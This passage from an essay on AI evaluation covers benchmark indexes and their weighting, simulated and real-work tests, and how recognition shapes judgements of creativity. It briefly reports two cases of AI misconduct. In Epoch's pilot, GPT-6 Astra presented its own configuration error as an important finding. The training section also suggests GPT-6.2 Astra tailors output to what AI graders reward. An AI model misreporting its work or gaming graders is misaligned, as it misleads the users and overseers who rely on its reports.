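A simulation lets researchers give every model the same market and change one thing at a time. The Princeton team switched Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from its own simple harness to two popular coding harnesses, and both models did worse. This is much clearer evidence of the harness's effect than Project Vend's second phase can give for any of its changes.

CEO-Bench can reward only what its designers built into the simulation. Chen and colleagues introduce it with the story of Steve Jobs, who in 1997 cut Apple's plans to four types of computer, before the company released the iMac and later the iPhone. An agent in CEO-Bench can narrow its focus in a similar way by concentrating on a few groups of customers, but it can't invent an iMac, because the simulator represents the product only as a single number for quality. The designers say they found no reliable way to evaluate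 new product ideas.

The simulator and records of previous runs are also public, so future models could be trained on those records and learn which advertising channel works best. A real market has no such published answers, and an agent has to sell its products to people who can decide not to buy them. Winning those customers may or may not be part of the ability being measured, but a company can't survive without them.

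For now, simulations seem better than real businesses for comparing models, provided that researchers use many seeds and report every run. Real businesses are more useful for finding problems that the simulators omit, such as pranksters, permits and staff who ask for the day off. They could also be used to test the simulations' predictive validity, meaning whether models with higher simulated scores go on to run more profitable businesses. That test would need far more than three models, because two unrelated rankings of three models match exactly one time in six.

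## How does the choice of benchmark change the conclusion?

Each test described so far covers one kind of work. People who want to know which AI model is most capable overall usually look at an index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single number. Two of the best-known indexes come from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers. The two indexes combine scores differently and don't always rank the same model first.

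### How the two indexes work

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average. Version 5.0.1 gives each of four categories a quarter of the total, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

| Category | Tests and their share of the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | Long business projects (15%), office tasks that involve several applications (5%), questions about long professional documents (5%) |
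| Coding | Changes to open-source software (15%), tasks at a command line (10%) |
| Science | Scientific tasks at a command line (15%), hard research problems (10%) |
| General | Factual questions, with a separate score for not inventing answers (15%), a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam (10%) |

A test left out of an index has a weight of zero. Artificial Analysis reports its mathematics tests separately from its index, so solving an open mathematical problem does not raise a model's score on the index. The index also has no test of fiction.

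A test's influence on the index depends on its scale as well as its weight. The business projects produce an Elo rating, as in chess, which Artificial Analysis converts to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A lead of 100 rating points becomes five percentage points and adds 0.75 to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the effect without changing the official weight.

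Nobody sets the weights in the Epoch Capabilities Index by hand. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a technique from educational testing, item response theory, which can compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D. The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places both on one scale. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

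1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.1, a model ten points above the difficulty should score 73% and a model 20 points below it 12%. A computer then looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a method that ranks models higher if they do well on hard benchmarks, and counts benchmarks as hard if capable models do badly on them. Capability and difficulty are worked out together, much like solving simultaneous equations, which works provided that enough models have taken the same tests. The choice of tests still affects the result. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks at 41, and if 30 of them tested coding, the index would largely measure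 coding ability.

Epoch AI's capability scores have no natural zero. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model that scores 165 isn't 10% more capable than GPT-5. Converting a lead into months of progress gives a better sense of its size. Epoch finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead is roughly four months of progress.

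### What they concluded in November 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on both indexes when Anthropic released it on 9 November. It scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra. On the other index it scored 65 and overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. It roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index but came second on the Artificial Analysis index. The blogger Zvi notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index only at its maximum effort setting. At the next setting down, the leading models all score 62.

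The two indexes disagreed more clearly about the previous generation. Epoch calculated a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Fable 5.1, but Artificial Analysis had ranked Fable 5.1 higher in September, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*. The 99% is the probability that Astra has the higher value on Epoch's scale, where the gap was about three points. It doesn't include the chance that a different set of benchmarks would have reversed the order. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) compared the models on nine tests. Astra won five and Fable 5.1 won four, which is close enough that the indexes could disagree without either being mistaken.

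Comparing scores over time is also risky. Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a newer version with a different mix of tests, so the five-point difference may not show how much the model improved.

### How changing the weights reverses a ranking

When two tests rank models differently, the weight given to each test can determine which model has the higher combined score. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% on AutomationBench, a test of office tasks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, Gemini scored 64.8% and Astra 68.1%.

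If the office test has weight w and the science test has the rest, Gemini's lead is

12.5w − 3.3(1 − w) = 15.8w − 3.3

Gemini therefore comes first if the office test counts for more than about 21% of the total, and Astra if it counts for less.

| Weight of the office test | Gemini 4 Carbon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.4 | 54.8 |
| 25% | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| 20% | 62.6 | 62.8 |
| 10% | 63.7 | 65.4 |

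Artificial Analysis gives its versions of these tests 5% and 15% of its index, the same ratio as in the second row. Weights of 4% and 16% would give the ratio in the third row and put Astra ahead. It would be hard to justify choosing one pair of weights over the other.

The scores may be even less certain than the weights. In September, Journal du Net reported a different score for Astra, 64.6%, on the same version of the science test, perhaps because the settings differed. With that score for Astra, Gemini would lead on both tests, so no choice of weights could put Astra first.

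An average can also hide differences that matter to a buyer. Mistral Large 4, for example, scored 26.0 overall but 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science (Raschka, *AA Intelligence Index*). Artificial Analysis now publishes separate indexes for particular professions. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, each index weights capabilities by how often they appear in that field's real tasks. These weights are easier to defend because each index has a definite purpose, such as helping an accountant choose a model.

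### The same models at work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete the tasks its own researchers give them. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

Success rates vary much more between particular tasks. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

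An overall success rate depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose researchers gave their agents only monitoring and serving code. If monitoring rose from 30% to 70% of the tasks, the overall rate would rise from 41% to 63% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI warned that part of the gain may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The overall rate could also understate improvement if researchers handed over harder tasks as they came to trust the agents.

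Epoch AI kept the tasks fixed and held models to the standards it expects of its own employees. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye tested six models on 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average, although according to Epoch's index, Astra was almost certainly the more capable model.

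Hong and colleagues count 65% as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about the models it was testing. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgement.

Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. That made sense for a test of what AI can't yet do, but it also meant that the 65% leaves out the clearest success. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, and none met the standard.

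Models score even lower on professional work. The research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a benchmark of long assignments in 11 fields, on 2 November. One assignment requires the AI to work through about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model completed 12% of the work and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. The fields count equally, so a model that scores zero in those two can't get more than 82% overall. Safety filters also lowered some models' scores in biology and computer security, where a refusal may be weak evidence that the model couldn't have done the work.

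The Remote Labor Index is a set of 240 real freelance projects. According to a reader's comment on the Epoch article, the best agent automated 2.5% of them, and GPT-5 automated 1.7%. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so these results are a poor guide to what the models of November 2026 can do.

Rankings can also change with the profession being tested. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra passed legal assignments at more than twice the rate of Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 ranks first on the Artificial Analysis index, which doesn't include the legal test, Harvey LAB-AA. On that test's main score, work gets no credit if it misses even one requirement or contains a serious factual error. A test that gave partial credit might show a much smaller gap.

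### Sixteen minutes or many hours

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a popular measure of capability based on how long tasks would take a person. It finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's early 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours at the 50% level, with a margin of error from five to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little to show where its limit was. In the full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

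In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared companies' internal data with benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Naam estimates that, at an 80% success rate, OpenAI's agents can complete real tasks of about 16 minutes and Google's can complete tasks of about nine. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Part of that gap comes from how task times are measured. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's times are for specialists, the full tenfold difference would reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to about three. The 80% threshold also matters. The same company's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, so a 50% threshold would give a figure nearer two hours than 16 minutes. Naam is probably right that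 benchmarks overstate how well agents do in real workplaces, but how much they overstate it is much less certain.

### Does progress in mathematics predict progress elsewhere?

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is how quickly AI advanced in mathematics.

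OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year when an upgrade to one model led to a run of major results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, thinks a similar run of discoveries could begin in AI research as soon as 2027, because that field also contains simple ideas that people overlooked for years.

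Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect rapid progress, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. Developers can train a model on millions of attempted proofs and have a computer discard the bad ones, but they can't do this as easily with management decisions or novels.

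AI research lies somewhere between the two. A program can measure whether a change to a model's training makes its predictions more accurate, but choosing which changes are worth an expensive experiment takes judgement. Infobae reports that OpenAI's initial-training staff credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said they developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with the company's coding agent. Staff who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Results in mathematics may therefore be a reasonable guide to AI's ability to do AI research, but a poor guide to its ability in "every field".

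A widening gap between AI's scores in mathematics and open-ended work wouldn't settle the dispute. Suppose its score in mathematics rises from 20% to 90% in a year while its score on open-ended work rises from 5% to 40%. The gap has grown from 15 points to 50, as Kapoor and colleagues would expect. But if the open-ended score reaches 85% the following year, Patel will have been right that mathematics was an early sign.

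To tell the two views apart, researchers would need to give several generations of models the same open-ended tasks and have experts judge the work without knowing which model did it. If scores rose soon after the jump in mathematics, even in fields where developers had done no special training, that would favour Patel. If scores stayed flat, or rose only where developers had built training tasks, that would favour Kapoor and colleagues.

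The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's doubled success rate suggests that gains reach beyond mathematics, though much of that work is also fairly easy to check. The results from Epoch and SemiAnalysis are consistent with a large gap, but they cover too short a time to show whether it is growing. AI's literary prose improved a great deal with fine-tuning, but that gain came from training on the task itself, not from mathematics.

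### Training towards the test

Developers can raise a benchmark score faster than the ability it is meant to measure, often unintentionally. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader rewards the successes, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. This method favours tasks that a computer can grade, which benchmarks also tend to use.

SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* counted more than 35 companies that sell environments for training AI agents. Some copy websites such as DoorDash so that agents can practise using them. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds. This practice may well make an agent better at ordering food online, which is a real skill. But suppose it adds two points to the agent's general ability to use computers and eight points to its skill with that style of website. A benchmark of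 similar websites would show a ten-point gain, but only two of those points would carry over to unfamiliar software.

Keeping the questions secret doesn't stop a developer from training a model on similar ones. Artificial Analysis tests office tasks on 657 private examples, but a developer can still build thousands like them.

Models may also learn to produce what graders reward. Artificial Analysis has AI judges assess the business projects, using models from three companies to reduce the bias a judge might have towards its own family. Zvi thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will score highly, which might not be what the user wanted. Using three judges won't help if they all reward the same superficial qualities.

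The best check is whether a gain also appears on a new test in a different format, preferably with human judges. Comparing indexes provides weaker evidence. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's internal version of the capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's version includes its own tests, so training towards them could explain the difference, but so could faster progress in the more recent period.

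Pachocki has proposed perplexity as a measure that doesn't depend on any list of tasks. It measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text in material it hasn't seen, and a lower value is better. But it covers only the first stage of training. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Someone who relied on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of the progress OpenAI's models made over that period, from failing most hard high-school competition problems to solving some research-level ones.

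### Is there one ability behind the scores?

Combining scores into one number makes most sense if the benchmarks measure something in common. Psychologists found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they call what the scores share a general factor. AI models show a similar pattern, which fits Desai and colleagues' finding that separate ability scores hardly improved their predictions.

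It is harder to say what the shared part consists of, because the standard factor methods that Kearns examined mostly pick up a model's size. The usual alternative predicts scores directly from size and computing power but ignores errors in the tests. Kearns combined the two approaches in a statistical model where size influences several underlying capabilities, which in turn influence the scores, with some measurement error. After allowing for complexity, this fitted published results better than the standard factor models did, and it predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than size alone. This is some evidence that the scores reflect more than size, but separate evidence is still needed that the resulting capabilities match the names people give them.

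Another alternative, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, scores each model on four abilities instead of one. It also adds human results, which expose a problem with a single scale. Some tasks are trivial for people but hard for AI, so no single difficulty rating fits both.

A general factor among models doesn't show that any one model has a general ability, because spending more on training may improve unrelated skills, such as translation and chess, at the same time.

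The main objection to describing AI scores in human terms, as Naam does in calling Epoch's index a general "IQ" score, is that AI abilities may not develop together as human abilities tend to. An employer who learns that an applicant won a mathematics prize can safely assume a good deal else about that person. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, argues that the same is not true of AI, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*. A few months after AI systems solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, a software engineer told several leading chatbots that his car had to go to a repair shop 50 metres away, and they advised him to walk there rather than drive.

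## Why does recognised achievement depend on other people?

A benchmark score reflects only what a system did on a set of tasks. A reputation as a great mathematician, novelist or founder also reflects what other people did, because somebody had to check the proofs, read the novels or buy the products. Others may then have cited the work, taught it, given it a prize or built on it. Ability is only one cause of these responses, which are all forms of uptake. Whether a test of AI should count uptake depends on which ability the tester wants to measure.

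### Person, domain and field

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi began his career believing that creativity happened inside a person's mind. A long study of young artists in Chicago changed his view. Some of the students who seemed most creative gave up art, while others who seemed to lack the right traits later produced work that critics called important. The women showed at least as much creative potential as the men, but 20 years later several of the men had achieved outstanding recognition and none of the women had.

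In a 1996 lecture, *Creativity and the Evolution of Culture* (Csikszentmihalyi, 1997), he described a "systems model" of creativity with three parts:

- The person changes something that already exists, such as a style of painting or a theory.
- The domain is the existing body of rules, knowledge and works, such as music or mathematics. Without it, nothing could count as new.
- The field is the group of people who decide whether the change becomes part of the domain. For Einstein's theories, a few leading physics professors were enough. For modern art in the United States, one estimate puts the field at 10,000 people in Manhattan.

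Csikszentmihalyi compares this to evolution, in which organisms vary, the environment selects some of the variations and genes pass them on. The selection is severe. Over half a million Americans told the census that they were artists, but people in a national survey knew of fewer than two living artists on average, and most of them named Picasso, who had already died.

Csikszentmihalyi claims that artists depend on other people to be creative, not just to become famous. In his view, a new work is original but not creative until the field accepts it, and we can't separate the person's contribution from society's reaction even in principle. On this view, Van Gogh's paintings became creative only when later artists, critics and collectors judged them by new standards.

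### New to its maker or new in history

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the philosopher Margaret Boden (2009) defines creativity, without mentioning recognition, as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable. She distinguishes two meanings of "novel". An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it, even if others had it before. It is historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody had it before.

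Boden's *Creativity in a Nutshell* gives the example of a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the comparison first, so hers isn't H-creative. But unless someone had led her to it, we would have to admit she had been truly imaginative.

H-creativity depends on what other people have already thought of, but not on how they respond. A mathematician who proves a new theorem and shows it to nobody has still had an H-creative idea. It is harder to define "valuable" without referring to other people, since for Boden it can mean interesting, useful or beautiful, among other things. A proof may be correct even if nobody reads it, but it is less clear how a story could be interesting if it interested nobody.

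The distinction helps explain what different tests of AI measure. An AI system that solved a First Proof problem was at best P-creative, because the problem's contributors had already solved it. Open problems test for H-creativity. Someone who wants to know what a system can do should care mainly about P-creativity, because a proof is no easier to find when someone else has an unpublished copy. As with ProofCouncil's borrowing from Schwartz, it is hard to establish that an idea was new to a system with access to so much published work.

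### Can a work be creative if nobody notices it?

In *A Commentary on the Social Perspective on Creativity* (2015), the psychologist Mark Runco objects that recognition may follow a creative act but isn't part of it. For example, the online psychology textbook Noba mentions Emily Dickinson, Van Gogh and Gregor Mendel, the founder of genetics, as neglected geniuses. Calling Mendel neglected implies that people were wrong to ignore his work, which suggests that it was already good at the time.

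Another psychologist, Robert Epstein, raised the objection in a debate with Csikszentmihalyi, published as *A Creative Dialog* (Csikszentmihalyi and Epstein, 1999). Epstein imagined Einstein emerging from the patent office in 1905 with three brilliant manuscripts and learning that someone else had proposed the same ideas a year earlier. He asked whether this would have made the accomplishment any less amazing. In Boden's terms, it would still have been P-creative. Epstein added that experts had rejected Copernicus, Galileo and the theory that continents move.

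Csikszentmihalyi replied that he had worked with hundreds of people who thought they were as creative as Einstein and turned out to be delusional. He didn't understand Einstein's physics, so without physicists' judgement he might have concluded that Einstein was delusional too.

This is a good argument for consulting experts, but it doesn't show that their verdict makes an idea creative. A court needs a jury to establish whether a defendant committed a crime, but the jury's verdict doesn't change what the defendant did. Csikszentmihalyi's own study relies on a similar distinction. He could say that the women in Chicago had as much creative potential as the men only because he had a way to assess it apart from their later recognition.

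Part of the dispute is about what "creativity" means. In the debate, Csikszentmihalyi distinguished creativity with a small "c", which serves a person's own fulfilment, from creativity with a capital "C", which implies acceptance by others. If the second kind means changing a culture, it requires other people, and a test of it measures influence. Reporting the result as a measure of what a person or an AI system can do would then be misleading.

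### Heegner's proof

Csikszentmihalyi thought it too metaphysical to ask whether Van Gogh would have been creative if nobody had ever changed their mind about his paintings, but a similar question in mathematics can have an answer.

Ordinary whole numbers split into primes in only one way. This can fail in larger number systems. If we allow the square root of −5, for example, then 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors can be split further. The class number measures how badly unique factorisation fails, and a class number of one means it doesn't fail. Mathematicians knew of nine number systems with class number one that were built from the square root of a negative number. A conjecture going back to Carl Friedrich Gauss in 1801 implied there were no others, and by 1934 Hans Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot had proved there was at most one more.

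In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a 58-year-old who had spent many years in electronics, published a proof that there is no tenth imaginary quadratic field with class number one. Hardly anyone believed it. His paper, *Diophantine analysis and modular forms*, was terse and used antiquated terms, and its original reviewer, in 1954, found the proofs unintelligible in several places. A second review, by S. J. Patterson in 2011, describes Heegner as an outsider who was poor and had recently been seriously ill. Birch writes in *Heegner Points* (2004) that nobody was left in 1952 who knew Heinrich Weber's old algebra textbook well enough to appreciate what Heegner had done with it.

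Harold Stark recalls in *The Gauss Class-Number Problems* (2007) that a 1963 conference in Boulder reaffirmed the view that Heegner's proof was wrong. People commonly said that it relied on an unproved conjecture of Weber's. Heegner did use that conjecture elsewhere in the paper, but not in this proof. He died in early 1965. Stark then published his own proof, which revived interest in Heegner's paper. By the end of 1967, Bryan Birch had established that Heegner was right, and several other mathematicians reached the same conclusion.

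Heegner's 1952 proof was essentially correct, and readers later realised they had been mistaken about it, though neither the paper nor the standard for a correct proof had changed. Van Gogh's critics, by contrast, came to like his paintings after adopting new criteria. A test that measured Heegner's ability by expert opinion in 1963 would have given him no credit for his most difficult work.

Patterson thinks that some of the experts' scepticism about Heegner's proof was justified, because the theory it relied on was difficult and the published accounts of that theory contained errors. Patterson also suspects that leading German mathematicians would have made more effort if Heegner had been established. A proof that a computer could check would have removed most of the reasons for doubt and made Heegner's reputation irrelevant to judging whether the proof was correct.

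The same paper contained a second achievement, which depended much more on other people. A congruent number is the area of a right-angled triangle whose sides are all whole numbers or fractions. For example, 5 is congruent because a right-angled triangle with sides 3/2, 20/3 and 41/6 has area 5. Heegner proved that every prime that leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 8 is congruent. Birch says that this work was clearly correct, but that nobody noticed its valuable new method.

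Birch simplified and generalised Heegner's method, then lectured on it in five countries between 1973 and 1975, but got very little immediate response. In 1982 Dick Gross and Don Zagier used what mathematicians now call Heegner points to prove a major theorem about elliptic curves. Much of the method's importance came from the work of these mathematicians, although the correctness of Heegner's own proof did not depend on them. Anyone measuring Heegner's influence should count what they did with his method and give them some of the credit.

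### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

History usually happens only once, so we can't tell how often a work as good as a famous one goes unnoticed. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, all then at Columbia University, got around this by creating several histories of an online music market. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the market, known as Music Lab, which had 48 songs by unknown bands and 14,341 participants, recruited mostly from a website for teenagers.

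Each participant could listen to songs, rate them and download them. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs, so they had to choose independently. Others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random among eight "worlds" and showed people only the download counts from their own world, which started at zero.

The measure of a song's quality was its share of downloads in the independent group, where nobody knew what anyone else had chosen. That share reflects how much the song appealed to these participants rather than its musical merit, but it is the right comparison for asking how far popularity follows people's own tastes.

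Salganik and colleagues used two other measures. The Gini coefficient measures inequality in downloads and is zero if every song gets the same number. If four songs took 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the downloads, it would be 0.45. Unpredictability is the difference between a song's market share in one world and its share in another, averaged over all pairs of worlds and all songs. For a song with 10% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another, the difference is eight percentage points.

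They ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and people in the eight worlds also saw each song's download count. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column with the most popular at the top. In both versions, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group, and success was less predictable. The ranked list, which made popularity harder to ignore, increased both effects.

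The songs and the kinds of listener were the same in every world, so nobody could have predicted exactly which songs would win, however much they knew about either. The researchers suggest that this is why experts so often fail to pick hits. It also means that one AI-written bestseller, or one flop, is weak evidence of how well a system writes, because in the real market we see how each book sells in only one world.

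Quality still mattered, since songs that did better with independent listeners also did better, on average, in the eight worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but those in between could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertising, reviews and far more products, so quality may matter less there than in the experiment.

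Salganik and Watts later tested whether false popularity could become real, in *Leading the herd astray* (2008), with 12,207 participants. They first let listeners establish which songs were popular, then inverted the ranking for some later participants, so that the most downloaded song appeared with the download count of the least downloaded. Most songs that falsely appeared popular did become more popular, and most that falsely appeared unpopular became less popular. But the very best songs recovered in the long run. People who saw the inverted ranking also downloaded fewer songs overall, which suggests that many of them listened to the songs at the top and didn't like them.

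### Famous names in science and art

The sociologist Robert Merton described a similar process among scientists in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968). Drawing largely on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, he argued that eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work, whether they write a paper together or make the same discovery separately. The name comes from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says those who have will receive more. Merton thought the effect was unfair to individuals but possibly useful to science, since an important paper gets more readers when its author is well known.

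Famous scientists get more citations, which could reflect their reputation or the quality of their papers. Huber, Inoua and colleagues separated these explanations in *Nobel and Novice* (2022) by sending reviewers the same finance paper and varying which author's name, if any, they saw. The paper had two authors, a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 65% of those who saw only the junior author's name and 48% of those who saw no name.

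Azoulay, Stuart and Wang found a much weaker effect in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014). They counted the citations that scientists' existing papers received after the scientists won a prestigious appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. The appointment couldn't have changed the quality of those papers, so any extra citations compared with similar papers by other scientists probably came from the new status. The increase was small and didn't last long, though it was larger when the quality of a paper was harder to judge. Reputation may therefore matter most when a reviewer has to decide quickly about an unfamiliar paper, and less once many specialists have had time to use it.

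Artists probably depend on reputation more than scientists do, because people have fewer ways to check whether a painting is good. In *Quantifying reputation and success in art* (2018), Fraiberger, Sinatra and colleagues reconstructed the exhibition histories of about half a million artists. They ranked galleries and museums by their position in the network of artists' moves between institutions. Artists who exhibited early at prestigious institutions usually kept that access and were less likely to stop exhibiting. Those who started on the edge of the network often dropped out, and few reached the centre.

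This fits the idea that early success brings later success, but doesn't prove it. Prestigious galleries try to choose good artists, and if they do this at all well, the artists they choose would do better anyway. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a comparison like the one in the finance paper, between similar artists where chance decided which of them got into a prestigious gallery.

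### A stable factor and a random one

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues offer a simple model of how ability and luck combine. They studied the careers of 2,887 physicists and found that each person's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other they published. Scientists often do their best-known work fairly early, but according to this analysis that is mainly because they publish more papers then.

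The model gives each scientist i a factor Qᵢ, which stays the same throughout a career, and each paper a random factor p, which comes from the same distribution for everyone. The number of citations c that a paper receives within ten years is

c = Qᵢ × p

A scientist with a Q of 20 will typically get twice as many citations per paper as one with a Q of 10, but any particular paper may get far more or far fewer. The model predicted how scientists' citations would grow over their careers, and Q also helped identify prizewinners.

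Q reflects more than talent. The researchers estimate it from citations, so it includes anything that regularly helps a person's papers get cited, such as a busy field, a famous laboratory or good co-authors. Fame probably doesn't have a strong effect of its own, though, because successful scientists' later papers would then have done better than their early ones, and the physicists' most cited papers didn't cluster late in their careers. The assumption that Q never changes may also be too simple. Liu, Wang and colleagues found in *Hot streaks in artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2018) that a person's biggest successes tend to come close together, as if Q rose for a few years and then fell back.

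Even with a fixed Q, a scientist can improve their best result by publishing more. Suppose Q is 10 and the natural logarithm of p follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of the papers will then get more than ten citations. If F is the probability that one paper stays below a given number of citations, the probability that all N papers do, including the best, is Fᴺ. Setting Fᴺ to one half gives the number of citations that the best paper has an even chance of beating.

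| Papers published | Median citations per paper | Median citations of the best paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 |
| 100 | 10 | 117 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 245 |

The scientist is equally able in the first and last rows. For someone with a Q of 20 who writes ten papers, the most cited paper has a median of 90 citations, so the scientist with half that Q and 100 papers will have the more cited best paper about two times in three.

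A person who published 1,000 papers would have an extraordinary career, but OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in a day. If people judge mathematicians and AI systems by their most celebrated results, AI systems gain an advantage from volume alone. Publishing the number of failures doesn't remove this advantage, because it would exist even if every attempt succeeded.

Taking logarithms turns the model into log c = log Q + log p, so the luck, log p, averages out over many papers. With the same spread of luck, an estimate of Q from ten papers would usually be right to within a factor of about 1.9, and one from 100 papers to within a factor of about 1.2. More papers make the estimate more precise without raising it.

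### When uptake belongs in the measure

Both of Messick's threats to validity apply to uptake. Counting it lets fame and luck distort the score, unless the construct includes uptake, in which case ignoring it leaves out part of what we claimed to measure.

A useful check is to imagine that everyone ignored the work. A correct proof would still be correct, so whether other people use it is noise in a measure of theorem-proving ability. But a company that nobody buys from hasn't shown that it can win customers, because winning customers means getting people to buy. The table applies this check to five possible claims about an AI system.

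| Claim | Uptake to count | Uptake to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| It can prove theorems | None, though a person or program must check the proofs | Citations, prizes, press coverage |
| It produces ideas that help mathematicians | Use of its methods in other people's proofs | Prizes, and citations that only mention that AI did the work |
| It writes stories that people enjoy | Judgements by readers who don't know the author or what other readers thought | Sales, prizes, fame |
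| It can win a readership | Sales, books finished, readers who come back | Sales due to its developer's promotion or to curiosity about AI |
| It can build a company | Payments, renewals, suppliers who keep trading with it | Purchases by its developer, customers who come to see an AI-run business |

In mathematics, other people check proofs, but their checking only provides evidence about whether a proof is correct. An unchecked proof should therefore be recorded as "unknown" rather than "wrong". This distinction would have helped Heegner, whose proof was dismissed for years before mathematicians accepted it as essentially correct. There is good reason to award the Millennium Prize only after mathematicians generally accept a proof, as its rules require, but a measure of proving ability can count a proof as soon as a computer has checked it.

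The second row is different because its claim is about usefulness. Bloom tests a method by whether it leads to the solution of other problems, so it is right to count what other mathematicians do with it. The unit distance method passed this test within a week, while Heegner's took decades, so a low score soon after publication is very weak evidence that a method isn't useful.

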